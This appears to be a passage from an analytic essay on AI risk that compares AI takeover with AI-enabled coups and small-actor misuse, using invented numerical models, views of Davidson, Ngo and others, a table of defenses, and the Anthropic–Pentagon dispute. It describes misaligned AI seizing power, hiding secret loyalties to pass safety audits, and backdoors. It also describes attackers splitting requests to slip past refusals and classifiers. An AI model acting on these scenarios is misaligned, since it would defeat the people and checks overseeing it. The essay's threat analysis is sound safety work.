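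AI rule is harder to assess because researchers disagree about whether it would leave people alive. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do* uses evolutionary biology and game theory to examine how powerful agents tend to come to coexist, and concludes that even misaligned AI would probably cooperate with people or avoid them. MIRI rejects a similar argument from economics, because trade can benefit both a stronger and a weaker party only while the stronger one can't gain more by force. Once people had cars, for example, they turned surplus horses into glue instead of continuing to trade with them.

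MIRI has the stronger argument if the system is a superintelligence, because the optimistic argument applies to agents that all have power, and people would have very little. The optimistic argument is more persuasive about an earlier period, when AI systems would still need people to run power stations and make computer chips. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on historical analogies, argues that a much more capable newcomer usually rebuilds its surroundings to suit itself, and the weaker party can't undo the result. People under AI rule might live well, but they would have no way to fix things if they didn't.

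The most permanent outcome isn't necessarily the worst one. A regime that tortured people for centuries might be worse than extinction, even if it eventually fell. AI rule could be better than rule by a human tyrant, although people would have even less chance of ending it.

### Would a human ruler be better than an AI ruler?

*Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025), a rough research note, leans towards the view that an AI takeover would be less bad than a takeover by one person or a small group. This is in slight tension with Davidson's ranking of AI takeover above AI-enabled coups, though most coups would not give anyone control of the whole world.

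Davidson's argument starts with how people and AI systems get their values. Evolution rewarded people for being selfish whenever they could get away with it. Developers try to reward AI systems only for good behavior, and can watch them much more closely than anyone can watch a person. Davidson thinks this is why the models of early 2025 were more patient, honest and selfless than most people.

Some experiments support this. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the essay quoted a study in which GPT-3.5 cooperated about 65% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 37% for people. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other. In another study, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents learned to cooperate over several generations, while groups of GPT-4o agents ended up betraying one another. These models are old, and as the commenter pointed out, they had nothing to gain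 or lose. The difference between Claude and GPT-4o also suggests that some AI systems are kinder than others.

But the average person and the average AI system won't be the ones taking over, so Davidson compares a person who would seize power with an AI system that would. This can reverse the result, because AI systems could have better values on average while the ones that seize power have worse values than their human counterparts. Suppose we score values so that higher is better, the average person gets 0 and the average AI system gets 1. Suppose also that the scores are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 for people and 3 for AI systems, because we know much less about what AI systems will value. If only those scoring below −1 seize power, the average human usurper scores about −1.5 and the average AI usurper about −2.8.

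Davidson describes this reasoning but partly rejects it. He argues that whether an AI system seizes power depends less on how good its goals are than on whether it is corrigible, meaning that it respects limits and accepts correction. A takeover would show that training for corrigibility had failed. It would be weaker evidence that the system had bad values, because a system could care about human welfare and take control to promote it.

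People who seize power are likely to be worse than average too. Davidson expects many of them to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, psychopathy and a willingness to manipulate others). They may also be sadistic or want revenge, whereas an AI system with strange goals would have no particular reason to torture anyone. But he sees some reason for hope about human rulers, because much of their cruelty serves to gain or keep power, and someone with unlimited wealth and no rivals would have less use for it.

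Davidson also gives a lot of weight to competence. An AI system able to take over the world would probably be too capable to start a disastrous war by mishandling a threat. A human ruler could avoid such mistakes by taking an AI's advice, but might ignore it.

Critics in the LessWrong comments disputed Davidson's account of AI values. One argued that training a system by trial and error often gives it a goal quite different from the one its developers intended, and that this goal may make no sense to people. Davidson expects AI systems to care about things humans recognize, because people and machines learn the same broad concepts from the world. But a recognizable goal can still be bad. An AI system devoted to well-organized computer code would have a goal that is easy to understand, and it might have no use for people.

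Davidson concedes much of this. He expects future systems to spend far more of their training on automated tasks, where they are rewarded for success rather than kindness. That could produce drives such as finishing projects on time or using resources efficiently, and a system with those drives might fill the future with things that have almost no value to people.

The critics' other main objection is that an AI takeover is much more likely to cause extinction. Hardly any competent person wants humanity to die out. Even a tyrant needs people to rule, because most of what people want beyond physical comfort involves others, such as their love or fear.

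Another commenter replied that no ruler has ever had absolute power. In the commenter's view, Hitler protected his inner circle partly because he needed their help, and he might have killed more than 95% of the people on Earth if he could have replaced anybody with an AI system he preferred. The critic answered that the survivors could still one day live under something better, which would be impossible after extinction.

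The objection about extinction weakens Davidson's conclusion the most. A surviving population has some chance of a good future even under a terrible ruler, and his argument about kind AI values helps only if those values survive the failure that led to the takeover. How likely that is depends on how hard alignment is. If developers usually succeed in giving AI good values but fail to make it accept correction, Davidson may be right. If MIRI is right that developers can't give AI a goal of their choosing, an AI takeover would almost always be worse than rule by a human, except one who enjoys inflicting suffering.

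### How the measure changes the ranking

Suppose a forecaster thinks superintelligence is almost impossible within five years but fairly likely later this century. All the numbers below are invented. The "share of the future lost" is how much of humanity's long-term prospects an event destroys, so extinction would count as 100%.

| | Small-actor attack | Lasting power seizure | AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
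| Chance within five years | 2% | 0.5% | 1 in a million |
| Deaths if it happens | 5 million | 2 million | 8 billion |
| **Expected deaths within five years** | **100,000** | **10,000** | **8,000** |
| Chance this century | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Share of the future lost if it happens | 0.1% | 50% | 90% |
| **Expected share of the future lost** | **0.03%** | **5%** | **9%** |

AI takeover ranks first among the three threats when they are compared by permanent loss of humanity's future, followed by misuse by powerful incumbents and then misuse by small actors. Ranking them by expected deaths within five years reverses this order.

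Davidson's argument would change the second ranking again. If the chance of each event stayed the same, but a human takeover destroyed 80% of the future's value and an AI takeover only 40%, the expected loss would be 8% from human takeover and 4% from AI takeover. The share of value each would destroy is much harder to estimate than deaths, because it depends on what sort of future is worth having as well as on what rulers and AIs would do.

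The first ranking is fragile for a different reason. Extinction would kill so many people that misalignment would rank above small actors, even by expected deaths within five years, if it had more than a 1 in 80,000 chance of killing everyone in that time. MIRI says it would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two. Anyone who agrees, and also thinks nobody could steer such a system, would put misalignment first on either measure.

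## Whether each kind of misuse depends on alignment succeeding

Nobody can use a very capable AI system to take over a country and keep control of it unless the system can be made to obey. Progress on obedience therefore makes a takeover by AI itself less likely, but it also gives a president or a chief executive a tool he could rely on to carry out a coup.

Small actors depend on alignment much less than powerful incumbents do. Someone trying to make a poison needs explanations and help with mistakes, and can judge the advice by whether the experiment works. If the AI system proves unreliable, he loses a few weeks. A president who puts an AI system in charge of his army has to trust it in a crisis that nobody can rehearse, and if it disobeys, it may take over the country.

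A participant in *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk*, an online discussion, argues that deliberate misuse will probably do serious harm before misalignment does, because alignment mainly becomes a problem once people can no longer fully check what an AI system produces.

### A simple model

The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Let

- *a* be the chance that the leading AI obeys its controllers,
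- *t* be the chance of an AI takeover if it does not,
- *s* be the chance of a power seizure if it does.

The risk of an AI takeover is then (1 − *a*)*t*, and the risk of a power seizure is *a*·*s*. The table uses *t* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.1.

| Chance that AI obeys (*a*) | AI takeover | Power seizure | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

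An AI takeover is three times as likely as a power seizure when the chance of obedience is 50%, and a third as likely when it is 90%. The two risks are equal at *a* = *t*/(*t* + *s*), which is 0.75 here. Two people could therefore agree about how ambitious presidents are and how dangerous disobedient AI would be, and still rank the dangers differently because one is more optimistic about alignment. MIRI thinks nobody could control a superintelligence, so in its view *a* is close to zero and power seizures by that route hardly matter.

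Progress on alignment still lowers the sum of the two risks. That sum is *t* − *a*(*t* − *s*), which falls as *a* rises whenever *t* is greater than *s*. In this example, each increase of 0.1 in *a* lowers the sum by 0.02, even after power seizure becomes the larger risk.

If *s* is greater than *t*, the result reverses. With *t* = 0.05 and *s* = 0.2, raising *a* from 0.5 to 0.9 would increase the total from 0.125 to 0.185. Inchul Yum made a similar argument in 2024, that alignment research probably makes the world less safe because it makes AI easier for malicious people to control.

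In *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, the philosopher Kirk-Giannini finds two faults in Yum's argument that the bad results of powerful, aligned AI, such as mass surveillance, outweigh the good ones, such as cancer detection. First, most of these results depend on better image recognition and language models, which are coming whether or not anyone solves alignment, and only the difference that alignment makes should count. Second, Yum leaves out the catastrophe that alignment research is supposed to prevent. Yum says that misaligned systems often fail harmlessly, like a translation program that mangles a name, but people who fear misalignment are worried about systems that pursue the wrong aim competently.

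Kirk-Giannini has a stake in the dispute, since Yum was criticizing an approach to alignment that Kirk-Giannini had helped propose. Still, his test is the right one. It is whether *t* is greater than *s* after weighting each outcome by how bad it is. He doesn't estimate either number.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, all takeovers are equally bad. If a human takeover is *k* times as bad as an AI takeover, raising *a* reduces the expected harm only when *t* is greater than *k*·*s*, which is true for the numbers in the table when *k* is below 3. Davidson leans towards thinking a human takeover would be worse. With these numbers, he could still favor alignment research if he thought a human takeover was twice as bad, but not if he thought it was four times as bad.

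It also keeps *s* fixed as *a* rises, although a plotter is more likely to try a coup if he is confident that his AI will obey. Davidson told Filan that solving alignment would raise the risk of a coup to the extent that people knew someone had solved it. If *s* doubled to 0.2 as *a* rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the risk of a power seizure would be 0.18 and the total would be 0.21, slightly above the initial 0.20. So alignment lowers the total only if plotters' greater confidence doesn't raise *s* too much.

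The model also leaves out small actors. A terrorist attack could happen whether or not the leading AI obeys its controllers. A fuller model would also include several leading AI systems, because a plotter with an obedient system might face rivals with equally obedient ones.

Published estimates don't give *t* or *s* directly. The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* reports Davidson's estimate of roughly 10% for an AI-enabled coup in the next 30 years. That figure roughly corresponds to *a*·*s*, so his *s* must be higher than 10% unless he is certain that AI will obey. If someone gives both an AI takeover and a power seizure a 10% chance, *t* is greater than *s* exactly when *a* is above 0.5. Such a person should expect further progress on alignment to lower the combined risk if they already think alignment will probably succeed. Some coups, however, might not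 require AI to be especially obedient.

### Refusing strangers and obeying the developer

Training AI systems to refuse harmful requests lowers the risk from small actors. But a system that refuses to help a would-be poisoner is obeying its developer, who decided what it should refuse. As developers get better at this training, they can control more precisely what their systems will and won't do, and a chief executive planning to use AI in a coup would need the same control.

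Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position* that alignment methods can serve any purpose. For example, the training that stops a chatbot from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from discussing the Tiananmen Square massacre. The paper collects cases in which incumbents already use these methods for censorship and manipulation. China's internet regulator reportedly makes companies prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether their systems give safe answers, along with 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the systems must refuse. About half of those prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. In the United States, Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disliked from Grok, his company's chatbot, and its tone soon changed.

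These cases show incumbents controlling what chatbots tell people, which is much less ambitious than a coup. Ball and Hackemann also note that this kind of training is fairly shallow, because users can get around it and further training can remove it. Censorship can still work if a few chatbots reveal banned information, but someone planning a coup needs to be much surer that his robots will keep following his orders. Current methods may therefore be good enough for censorship even if they are not yet good enough for seizing power.

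### A tradeoff that may be avoidable

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) examine whether progress on alignment has to increase misuse. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better than people at virtually every mental task. A misaligned AGI might take control of humanity, and whoever an aligned AGI serves might use it to do the same.

They argue that people may be able to avoid this tradeoff, because it doesn't follow from the meaning of alignment. They call an AI system aligned when its goals match those of some group, the alignment target. A system aligned with a company's board might harm everyone else, since it gives their interests no weight. If the target instead included every being whose interests matter morally, there would be no outsiders to harm.

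Alignment also comes in degrees. A system might be aligned well enough not to seize power itself, but not well enough to carry out someone's elaborate plan to seize it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that a system might also be aligned too poorly to rule out an AI takeover, but well enough for someone to use it for a single catastrophic act.

It also matters whether a system's goals match its controller's at present (static alignment) or keep matching when the controller's goals change (dynamic alignment). A president might want his robots to guard the parliament in January and to arrest its members in June. Dynamically aligned robots would do both. Robots statically aligned with his January goals might refuse in June, which would spoil the coup. But a system whose goals no longer match anyone's is misaligned, so static alignment can bring back the danger of an AI takeover.

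Developers might also build systems that are less inclined to seek power even if they are misaligned. The goal "have fun tonight" gives a system less reason to seek power than the goal "maximize pleasure", because more resources could always help with the second. Systems that follow habits suited to particular situations, instead of making long plans, might also seek less power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think such designs could lower the risk of an AI takeover without giving anyone finer control over the systems. They doubt that the designs would remove the risk, because habits can include seeking power and a system clever enough to count as AGI would probably plan.

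They are more pessimistic about the methods developers actually use. One method trains a system on ratings of its answers. Another, representation engineering, alters the activity inside a system, for example to make it more or less honest. Someone with full access to a system can use either method to change whom it serves. A company could align its AGI with all of humanity, and its chief executive could have engineers realign it with himself the next day.

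This is the best argument in the paper, and it applies mainly to incumbents. For ordinary users, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that training for helpfulness and honesty makes dangerous answers more useful, while training for harmlessness has the opposite effect. They add that a system never trained to be helpful and honest would be much less dangerous. That is probably true, but it matters less now that companies sell helpful systems to millions of people. Nobody is going to withdraw those systems, so better refusals help against misuse by small actors.

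One paper concludes that some influential alignment techniques probably raise the chance of catastrophic misuse, though it calls the matter speculative and examines only a few techniques.

### Whether AI should resist its controllers

An AGI determined to resist misuse might be very good at resisting it. Developers could try to build one, but doing so would conflict with another aim of safety research, making AI corrigible. A system that lets people correct its goals may also let a usurper replace those goals.

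One commenter on the report by Davidson and colleagues objects to building AI that acts on its own values instead of following instructions. The commenter argues that if the values turned out to be terrible, nobody could change them, and the system might have to take over to enforce them. Another commenter replies that some built-in values are a natural extension of training a chatbot not to help with a bomb or a coup.

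A compromise would be a system that refuses to help with a coup but doesn't resist retraining. People could then fix its mistakes, but a plotter could also retrain it, so the protection would depend on stopping any one person from retraining it alone.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore put much of their hope in measures that don't make AI more obedient. Robustness research tries to keep a system's behavior stable under unfamiliar or hostile inputs, which would make the system harder for users to trick. They admit that nobody could redirect a perfectly robust system with bad goals, so even robustness may involve some tradeoff. They are more confident about reducing races between developers and requiring outside experts to assess risks before a release. In the simple model, such measures would lower *t* and *s* without changing *a*.

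They also think social conditions affect misuse more than they affect a sudden AI takeover. Laws can't restrain a hostile system once it is powerful enough to defeat everyone, whereas a person's chance of misusing AI depends on who has access, who is watching and what else that person controls. This is a reason to expect laws to do more about *s* than about *t*, at least after a powerful system exists. Before then, they could do a good deal about both.

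### How a coup attempt could help AI take over

Davidson describes the two dangers as a pair of very similar threat models:

| | AI takeover | AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Humanity develops superhuman AI | Humanity develops superhuman AI |
| Step 2 | The AI is misaligned and seeks power | A small group controls the AI |
| Step 3 | The AI seizes power for itself | The AI seizes power for the group |

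The methods in the last step could be the same, and Davidson thinks most of the detailed coup scenarios would also work as AI takeover scenarios.

A plotter decides whether to attempt a coup based on whether he believes the AI will obey him, but under the simple model, people attempt coups only if it actually will. Davidson told Filan that a president who knew his AI was misaligned would be unwise to give it a robot army. A president who wrongly believed it was loyal might go ahead, and his coup would lay the groundwork for an AI takeover. Misalignment wouldn't prevent that coup attempt, but it would change who ended up in charge.

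The commenters give several reasons why such an attempt would help misaligned AI. Most people would oppose the plot, so the plotter would have few people to supervise his AI systems. He might train the systems to hide their loyalties and pass safety audits, skills that a misaligned system could also use. He might also rush one company's AI into the military, or carry out plans from an AI adviser that he didn't fully understand. A misaligned system could also increase its own influence by seeking out ambitious people and helping them gain power. One commenter compares this to the conquistadors' strategy of divide and rule.

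Adding this to the model raises *t*. Suppose that, if the leading AI is disobedient, there is a 20% chance that somebody attempts a coup with it anyway, and that the attempt doubles the chance of an AI takeover from 0.3 to 0.6. The average *t* is then 0.36, and at *a* = 0.5 the risk of an AI takeover rises from 0.15 to 0.18. Preventing coup attempts would therefore reduce the risk of an AI takeover as well as the risk of a coup.

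Filan hoped that plotters would foresee this risk. A chief executive who built an AI system secretly loyal to him would have learned that AI can hide its loyalties, and should worry that it was also hiding some from him. Even if he were 95% sure of its loyalty, a 5% chance of handing the world to a machine would be a bad bet for someone whose life is already comfortable.

Davidson wasn't convinced, because the ability to deceive outsiders doesn't show that a system is inclined to deceive its makers. He added that a company could train a system to pass other people's tests while keeping more sophisticated tests for itself. And if the company was already willing to sell the system, it had presumably accepted most of the risk that the system was misaligned. Filan replied that a coup would require spreading the system more widely and quickly than the company otherwise would. Davidson agreed that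 this was some reason for hope, but he expected companies to spread their AI everywhere regardless.

Davidson also expects secret loyalties to become possible before AI systems can scheme successfully on their own. A company could use a million AI systems to hide a loyalty, whereas a scheming system would have to work out alone how to pass tests it had never seen. If he is right, there may be a period of unknown length in which *s* is higher than *t* and progress on obedience would increase the total risk.

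By contrast, another commenter suggests that a human takeover might be the best thing that could happen, if it would destroy only a tenth as much of the future's value as an AI takeover and would end the race that makes an AI takeover likely. On those assumptions, a human takeover would be worth having whenever the chance of an AI takeover was above 10%.

The reply is that a successful coup would mostly happen when an AI takeover was unlikely anyway. If AI systems seize a country and hand it to the person who asked for it, alignment has probably gone fairly well. The simple model assumes the extreme case, in which power seizures occur only when the AI is obedient and so never prevent an AI takeover.

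A third commenter doubts that a successful coup would be so reassuring about alignment. Misaligned AI might leave a human ruler in place as long as he was useful, for instance in dealing with other countries. And a world that had failed to take fairly easy precautions against coups had probably neglected alignment too. I find this a persuasive reason for caution about any country where a coup has just succeeded, and it strengthens the case against welcoming one.

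### Misaligned coalitions

Richard Ngo proposes dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on his research at OpenAI, he points out that misusing an AI agent will increasingly mean telling it to do something by itself. After that first instruction, misuse and misalignment may look the same.

Ngo suggests talking about "misaligned coalitions" instead, meaning groups of people and AI systems that try to take power illegitimately. Terrorist groups and law-breaking corporations could be examples. The people or the AI systems might be in charge, or nobody might know which. He thinks that engineers and governments can usually deal with the coalition without finding out who is in charge.

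His technical argument is that work against one danger closely resembles work against the other:

| Against misalignment | Against misuse |
|---|---|
| Monitor what AI systems do | Monitor what users ask them to do |
| Detect a system that may suddenly switch to a different plan | Detect a hidden trigger that somebody built into a system |
| Stop one AI system from prompting another to do harm | Stop a person from prompting an AI system to do harm |

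Ngo argues that which actor is involved matters more for policy. A state's biological weapons program calls for different policies from a terrorist's, possibly including different policies on open weights. The problem of misaligned AI also depends on where the system is deployed. A system on a lone server in the Bahamas is a different problem from one that serves a million customers, or one that a major military has installed throughout its forces.

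Ngo would therefore sort coalitions by size. People who worry about small coalitions tend to fear that AI will spread too widely, while those who worry about large ones tend to fear that too few people will control it. He suspects that Democrats and Republicans tend to differ on which worries them more, and he wants to describe the danger in a way that keeps AI safety from splitting along party lines.

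### When it matters who leads

Ngo's advice makes sense in an emergency. If a hundred military drones stop obeying their commanders, the first job is to disable them, whether a colonel or an AI system is responsible.

Planning is different, because progress on alignment affects the risks from AI-led and human-led coalitions in opposite ways. In the table of invented risks, raising *a* from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the total from 0.20 to 0.12. The total doesn't show that the share of successful coalitions led by people, rather than AI systems, rises from one-quarter to three-quarters. More work on obedience would therefore do little about most of the remaining danger.

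Safety tests may also work less well against a secret loyalty ordered by a company's leaders than against accidental misalignment. Davidson told Filan that a team building a secret loyalty into a system could train it to pass the company's safety tests if they had access to the tests' code. A system misaligned by accident would not usually have had that help. The company's leaders would be the obvious people to fix a problem that a test found, unless the problem was a loyalty they had ordered.

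Arresting the people involved in a coup might end it if they were leading it, but an AI system leading the coup could recruit replacements. Human leaders may also lose their followers or surrender in return for an amnesty, but nobody knows whether a misaligned system would accept a comparable deal.

Ngo's definition also covers only groups that want power. It fits an attempted coup or an AI takeover well, but it leaves out an attacker who only wants to kill people. Calling every dangerous group a misaligned coalition would make it easy to overlook the small actors who need the least help from AI.

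It is sometimes unclear who leads. Ball and Hackemann describe Western chatbots that censor their answers to prompts in Simplified Chinese, because the Chinese government has heavily influenced the text available for training. This looks like misalignment to the developers, who may never have intended it, but for the Chinese government it extends a deliberate policy of censorship. A developer could correct the training data without settling which description is right, but another government deciding whether to complain to China would need to know how much of the effect was deliberate.

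A ruler whose AI systems had put him in power could face a harder version of the same problem. He could test whether he was in charge by ordering them to shut down, but by then he might depend on them for his army, his police and his own safety.

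## Which defenses work against which misuser

Most defenses against AI misuse need people to run them, and some of those people could misuse AI themselves. An AI company's filter can stop a stranger from getting help with a pathogen, but the company's chief executive may be able to have the filter turned off.

| Defense | Who runs it | Against small actors | Against powerful incumbents | Against misaligned AI |
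|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Developer | Useful, unless the user tricks the model | Weak against the developer, who can retrain the model | Weak, since a system may only appear to have learned it |
| Output classifiers | Developer | Useful | Weak against anyone who can switch them off | Some use, if they catch dangerous output |
| Identity checks | Developer | Useful against strangers | Almost none | None |
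| Protection of model weights | Developer | Useful against thieves | Useful against foreign states, not against the company's leaders | Makes it harder for a system to copy itself elsewhere |
| DNA synthesis screening | DNA suppliers | Useful if the attacker has to order DNA | Weak against states with their own laboratories | Useful if the system has to order DNA |
| Public-health preparedness | Governments | Reduces deaths | Reduces deaths, unless the government is the attacker | Reduces deaths from a pathogen |
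| Model rules against power seizures | Developer | Some use | Useful against customers, weak against the developer | Weak |
| Checks for secret loyalties | Developer and outside auditors | Can find triggers that outsiders planted | Useful if the auditors are independent | May also find hidden aims |
| Shared access and several suppliers | Governments and companies | Little use | Useful against any one company or office | Some use, if the systems don't all fail together |
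| Divided authority inside companies | Boards and staff | Stops a lone thief | Useful if the boss can't replace the people who refuse | A system has to win over more than one person |
| Legal limits on surveillance and weapons | Legislatures and courts | Little use | Useful while courts are independent | Keeps some weapons out of AI control |
| Logged, monitored internal use | Developer, ideally with an outsider | Useful against thieves | Useful if the boss can't edit the logs | Useful |

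### Stopping a small actor

Someone with a grudge and a little knowledge of biology might ask an AI system to help make a known pathogen. The developer has probably trained the system to refuse, by rewarding it for turning down dangerous requests. A refusal interrupts the attack at the planning stage, but the attacker may get around it by splitting the project into questions that each look like homework.

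Output classifiers are meant to catch what refusal training misses. A classifier is a separate model that reads the main model's answer and blocks it if it looks like help with a weapon, so an attacker has to get past both. Classifiers sometimes block honest researchers too, which is a reason to limit them to a few dangerous subjects. Neither defense is much use if the weights are open, because anyone running the model can retrain it not to refuse and leave the classifier out.

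A developer can check the identity and workplace of researchers who need the blocked answers, then give them a less restricted version. This keeps down *N*, the number of people with access to the most dangerous abilities in the earlier formula for expected deaths. It may also lower *t*, the share who try, because people who have handed over their passport details have more reason to expect arrest. But Bruce Ivins, who may have sent the anthrax letters, would have passed any such check because he worked on anthrax professionally.

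Refusals, classifiers and identity checks depend on the developer controlling the model, so a thief who copied the weights could avoid all three. Developers can make theft harder by keeping the weights on few machines, encrypting them, and limiting how much data can leave the building. The last measure helps because a large model's weights are so big that copying them over a slow connection could take a long time.

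DNA synthesis screening works even if every protection at the AI company has failed. Biologists usually order particular stretches of DNA from a supplier, who can compare the order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and ask who the customer is. If the supplier refuses the order, an attacker with perfect instructions still lacks the material. But he might split the order among several suppliers or find one that doesn't screen, and screening doesn't stop someone who already has a natural strain.

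Public-health preparedness reduces *H*, the number of deaths if an attack succeeds, though it doesn't prevent the attack. Early detection, stocks of masks and drugs, and fast vaccine production all help, no matter how the attacker got the pathogen.

Several imperfect barriers can together stop most attackers. Suppose refusal training stops 70% of would-be attackers, classifiers stop 80% of the rest, and DNA screening stops half of those who remain. Only 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 3%, get through. An employee with access to an unrestricted model faces only the DNA screening and gets through half the time. A government with its own DNA laboratory faces none of the three barriers. These numbers are invented, and the 3% is probably too low, because someone clever enough to get past refusal training is also more likely than most to fool a classifier.

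Developers need to be able to turn these protections off for some legitimate work. The laboratory trial with beginners, for example, needed models without the usual biology classifiers. A chief executive planning a coup could also turn the protections off. A government may be able to buy or demand a less restricted version, and it can exempt its own laboratories from screening. It also runs the public-health system, so it could vaccinate its soldiers before releasing a pathogen.

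### Restraining the people in charge

Anthropic and OpenAI have written rules that could stop their models from helping people seize power. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the values and behavior the company wants its models to have. It lists a few things Claude should never do, including helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the military or the economy. Anthropic also wants Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately even if Anthropic asks. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections or other checks still apply, and whether the people involved are acting openly.

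The late 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, lists mass surveillance alongside terrorism and weapons of mass destruction among the harms OpenAI's models should never assist. OpenAI also promises not to let people use its models to erode participation in civic processes. These commitments cover much of what an aspiring ruler would want from AI.

Such rules work best against customers. A president who asked a commercial model to plan the arrest of the opposition might get a refusal and have to look elsewhere. The rules work less well against the company, which wrote them and can train its next model on different ones. Anthropic's constitution also covers only its general-access models, and Anthropic has specialized models that don't fully fit it. Publishing the rules still helps, because a chief executive who wanted to drop them would have to do it publicly or have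 staff secretly train a model that broke them.

Somebody also has to check that a model follows the published rules. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe three ways an attacker could make a model serve their own purposes. A political slant is the easiest to detect. A backdoor is harder, because the model behaves normally until it meets a trigger, such as a particular phrase. A sophisticated secret loyalty, in which the model looks for opportunities to serve the attacker without needing a trigger, is the hardest. Banerjee and Aarne think backdoors are already feasible, but current models lack the intelligence, agency and awareness of their situation for a sophisticated secret loyalty.

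Auditors can test a model in many situations for suspicious behavior, or search its weights for malicious patterns. In published trials, outside auditors have found some of the hidden aims that researchers planted in models and missed others. Full access to the model has helped, but a company with something to hide would decide how much access auditors got.

Incumbents also have less to gain from loyal AI if other people have AI that is just as good. If legislators, courts, rival companies and outside researchers all had access to the best models, they would have a better chance of noticing a plot and resisting it.

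Governments can limit the damage from a secret loyalty in one company's AI by buying from several suppliers. If three companies each supplied a third of an army's robots, a plotter at one company would control only a third of them. That may still be too many, since Davidson thinks a tenth could be enough if the rest did nothing. The other robots would therefore have to be ready to act in a constitutional crisis. The three companies would also need to use different underlying models, or one hidden loyalty might affect all the robots.

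Dividing authority inside a company prevents any one person from changing a model or its safeguards alone. How much this helps depends on who can replace the people whose approval is needed. Suppose a secret change needs approval from three people, and each has a 10% chance of agreeing. The chance that all three agree is 0.1%. But if the chief executive can fire anyone who refuses, and try up to ten candidates for each post, his chance of filling one post with a willing person is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. His chance of filling all three is about 28%. By then many people would have refused, and any of them might talk, which is why legal protection for whistleblowers matters so much here.

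Legal limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons can bind both governments and companies. A statute that plainly bans the use of armed robots against citizens also gives a soldier, an engineer or an AI system trained to obey the law a clearer reason to refuse an order to use them that way. But governments often leave themselves exceptions. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, restricts live facial recognition by the police but doesn't apply to military or national security uses.

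### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, Anthropic tried to hold the US military to limits stricter than the law. According to the company's court petition, as summarized in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Department of Defense began using Claude in March 2025 under a government-specific usage policy. That September, the department insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

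The dates below come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post based on the appeals court's opinion. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February, he met Amodei and demanded that Anthropic accept that term within three days. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared that Claude presented a significant supply chain risk, and on 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

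Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic challenged him in two courts. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains how the courts reached opposite results on the same facts. The first law covers the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a national security system. On 27 August, a federal court in California held that the department had used this law unlawfully and issued a permanent injunction. The second law is broader, covering the risk that "any person" might sabotage or manipulate a system. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one that this law applied to Anthropic.

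The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but found its motives irrelevant. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude's design to block authorized military functions. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, did not think the law allowed the government to blacklist a company for "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

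On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed this on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). As of 20 November, the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant the rehearing because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

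Anthropic's two limits were meant to constrain the Pentagon, and Anthropic enforced them through its contract and Claude's training. The Pentagon responded by dropping Claude. The limits kept Claude out of surveillance and autonomous killing, but they did not prevent the government from doing either with another supplier's model. Having several suppliers protects a government from a disloyal company, but it also makes it easier for the government to drop a company that refuses a request.

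The Pentagon also has a reasonable concern. A company that could disable an army's software during a war would itself be a powerful incumbent. A commander would find it hard to tell a restriction he didn't know about from a secret loyalty, since either could make the system follow its maker's wishes over his. The important difference is that Anthropic stated its restrictions openly before the dispute reached court. Judge Henderson's reading of the law would preserve that difference.

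The majority's reading could make it harder to defend rules against AI models helping with power seizures. If a restriction in Claude's design can count as a supply chain risk whatever the reason for it, a rule against helping with a coup might count as one too. The department would presumably have to show that the rule could interfere with work it was entitled to do. But under Anthropic's constitution, Claude would sometimes have to judge legitimacy, and a military lawyer could easily imagine it judging wrongly in an emergency. If governments respond by choosing the least restrictive models, they will be using models without rules against power seizures, and government use is where those rules matter most.

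### Amodei's proposals of June 2026

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that the state regulate powerful AI models roughly as the US Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. A qualified outside body would have to test every model above a certain size for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. The tester could be a government agency or a private organization that the government licenses and inspects.

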